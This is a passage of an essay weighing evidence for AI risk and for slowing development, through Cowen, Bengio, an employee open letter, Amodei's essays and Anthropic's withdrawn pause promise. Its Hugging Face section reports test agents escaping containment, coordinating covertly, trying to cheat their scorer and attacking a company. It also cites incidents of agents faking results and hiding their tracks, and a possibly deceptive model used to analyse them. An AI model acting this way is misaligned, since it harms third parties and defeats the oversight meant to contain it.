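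Cowen's better argument for speed is about the standard of proof. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) posted a description of an interview in which he said that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case. He thought they were too willing to limit freedom and empower the state to reduce "a risk that is far from certain".

Bengio wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", because there is a serious case that AI could be dangerous and the stakes are so high. He also thinks some risks would be so catastrophic that they need special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". He treats the size of the harm as a reason to investigate, and accepts that an investigation might find the danger to be tiny. His evidence of danger is separate, and is mainly that nobody knows how to make a very intelligent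 AI behave as its developers intend.

Under the threshold formula for inductive risk, Cowen and Bengio could both be right about different policies, even though each can sound as though he is trying to put the burden of proof on the other. Suppose a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as wrongly giving up AI permanently. A permanent ban would then be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it was above 1%. A short delay that also prevented the catastrophe, but did only a tenth as much harm as a ban, would be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.1%. If the delay only halved the danger, the chance would have to be above about 0.2%.

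So "far from certain" is a good objection to abolishing AI or setting up a surveillance state, but a poor one to a minor precaution. People take out fire insurance even though a fire is far from certain. Bengio's demand justifies worry but doesn't establish which precaution to choose. Much of the disagreement between Bengio and Cowen is about how burdensome precautions would be, since Bengio writes about slowing down for a while and Cowen about an expanding state.

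### When the horror replaces the evidence

It is harder to find anyone who openly argues that AI will probably kill everyone on the grounds that this would be terrible. The people whom Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote as examples of extreme rhetoric usually say something slightly different. Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, said he did not understand people who deny that AI could threaten human existence: "Do y’all have no imagination? There’s so many ways to wipe out humanity".

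Imagining a way for something to happen is a reasonable answer to someone who says it is impossible, but it does not show that the thing is likely. A person can imagine hundreds of ways to die while walking to the shops, and imagining a hundred more gives them little reason to think the walk is more dangerous.

In a passage that the paper quotes, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" because people can't deal with a threat to the whole species without "getting worked up about it and catastrophizing". He may be right that frightened people act sooner. But panic would be just as useful for raising support if the chance of disaster were one in a thousand, so its usefulness isn't evidence of how frightened people should be. If people follow his advice, their alarm also becomes poor evidence for everyone else, because they would be alarmed whether the risk was large or small.

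### Asking for a brake

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the American government. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI research done by AI will accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

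In an open letter, employees at major AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace of AI development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported inaccurately that they had urged the government to slow AI down. TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post in favour of the letter, stresses that asking to prepare for a slowdown is different from asking for one now. Someone can want the means to slow AI without believing that a disaster is imminent, or even that development is too fast.

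The letter therefore requires much less evidence of danger than a demand to stop would, and people with quite different estimates of the danger signed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" and wanted it to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would be better than a panicked one. Neither man's signature is evidence that he shares all the other's beliefs. Similarly, researchers who interviewed early signatories of the 2023 public call for a pause found that most did not expect the apocalypse it warned of, and one said he "disagreed with almost every line".

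Tools for halting AI development could still have serious drawbacks. A system that can stop dangerous research everywhere would have to monitor a lot of harmless research, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that global controls on computing could lead to tyranny. These drawbacks are a reason to compare designs before building such a system, but they can't show that AI development will never need to stop.

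### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Amodei signed the letter and went further in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both reasons are evidence about risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

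He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because people would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that time were too weak for anybody to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That argument is about how much good a delay would do. Someone could accept it without thinking AI was safe in 2023. They could also favour a delay now because today's models are worth studying, without thinking AI had become more dangerous.

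In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, it has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. The first reason is about what a pause would lead to, and the second is about benefits to weigh against the risks. Only the third is about how dangerous AI is. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", so he seems to think the first two reasons would not be enough without the third.

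His argument for the third is that the danger depends on what people do. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and said that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He is right that the chance is not fixed, which is why a risk claim should state the precautions it assumes. But people cannot always make a danger very small even if they can reduce it, and they may not do so even when they can.

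TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and says Amodei has to assert it because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, likewise points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. These interests are a reason to ask for better evidence, which will have to come from what AI systems and their developers do.

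### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced the agents' usual safeguards to measure what they were capable of. The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed-off environment. Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, drawing on the two main reports on the incident, that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up work, and about 700 eventually took part in attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

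Nobody had told the agents to attack it. Many of them had concluded that their tasks were impossible and begun looking for ways to cheat the program that scored them, and the attack became part of that effort. An earlier sign of trouble was that agents had been leaving notes for one another during training since May. In early July OpenAI took the system they were using offline and rebuilt it, but they found another way to use it.

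OpenAI wrote one of the two reports. The other was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and two of its members wrote the report with a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited their investigation to the single week of the attack and let them into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI's report covered the full two months in less depth.

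The incident is strong evidence about some claims and weaker evidence about others. Suppose someone was 80% sure that OpenAI could reliably contain its agents during tests. If such an attack had a 2% chance of happening with reliable containment and a 40% chance without it, the likelihood ratio is 0.05:

(4 : 1) × 0.05 = 1 : 5

That person should now be only about 17% sure. Suppose the same person had thought there was a 10% chance that AI would one day cause a global catastrophe, and that an attack like this was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. The 10% estimate should then rise to about 18%. Someone who thinks careless companies would have such accidents in either world should raise their estimate less.

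OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and given the agents hacking tasks for the test, so the attack is weaker evidence of how an ordinary customer's chatbot will behave. Those conditions don't excuse the failure of the containment, which was there because the agents might do something dangerous.

The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, which Amodei admitted makes it easy to dismiss, but the low damage may only mean that the agents were not very capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that agents will soon be much better at hacking and will behave just as badly. Better hacking would continue a trend, but the agents' behavior may improve if companies learn from what happened. OpenAI has said that it slowed some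 research and strengthened its security and monitoring.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", a remark quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Cotra was describing how serious the behaviour was, but readers could easily mistake the figure for a probability. Being halfway to an outcome does not imply a 50% chance of reaching it, since the remaining steps may be much harder or much easier.

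It is also unclear why the agents behaved as they did. Some wrote about obeying the collective, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the others. They may have picked this up from their training or from reading one another's messages, and each cause would call for a different remedy. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The experts could then find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

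METR could not read all the messages by hand in the time available, so it relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but were "not confident" that they would have. One of them told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than any account of motives, since a program can count messages without interpreting them.

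Similar things have happened elsewhere. In May 2026, before the attack, METR published a report describing 44 incidents in which agents from several leading developers acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or covering their tracks. This makes it hard to blame a single company. However, calculating a rate from the 44 incidents would require knowing how many tasks agents had completed without trouble.

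A good follow-up investigation should be able to reassure people as well as alarm them. Lawfare quotes Amodei as writing that an honest search for evidence "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Suppose investigators run the same agents again under better containment, and none of them tries to get out. Someone who would have treated an escape as evidence of danger should treat this result as evidence against it, after allowing for the chance that the agents knew they were being tested.

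### A promise to pause

Companies, like the council, can set their threshold before they have the evidence. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A competitor's progress can't make Anthropic's model any safer. A test might find a dangerous ability in a new model for which Anthropic has no adequate safeguard. Under the new condition, the company might then pause if its nearest rival was a year behind, but carry on if the rival was a month behind. The model and the test result are the same in both cases. So the change concerned what a company should do about a danger, and presenting it as a discovery that the danger was smaller would have been a fallacy.

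Anthropic's stated reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is the argument about China applied to companies instead of countries. It concerns risk as well as lost revenue. A company that pauses when a rival is close behind is likely to be overtaken, and if the rival is much more careless, the pause can raise the total risk. If the company has a long lead, a pause will usually lower the total risk.

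But every company can make this argument. If each of five developers goes ahead because the other four are less careful, at least four of them are wrong about at least one rival. Each will also tend to judge its rivals' caution harshly and its own kindly, because that lets it continue. Anthropic's old promise depended mainly on its own models and safeguards, but the new one also depends on how far ahead the company thinks it is, which gives it another opportunity to reach the answer it wants.

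The old promise may have been useful to other people even if keeping it would have achieved little. It let rivals and legislators know that one company thought a pause might be necessary, and it would have made carrying on embarrassing. But a promise that a company would break under pressure could have misled anyone who relied on it, and withdrawing such a promise beforehand is more honest than breaking it later.

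In November, Amodei said that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This does not restore the old promise, which applied when safeguards were inadequate, because the new one applies only if the company's leaders give up hope of ever having adequate ones. He did not say what evidence would change their minds, so readers can't easily tell in advance what would count as keeping his word.

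A law that binds every developer removes most of the cost of acting alone, so a company that stopped promising to pause because of that cost should welcome such a law. In the same essay, Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, set speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pace the most advanced AI in general. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. Both actions fit the reason Anthropic gave in February, though supporting a law commits the company to little while no legislature is about to pass one. Its support for a binding limit would be better evidence if the limit would delay its own next model.
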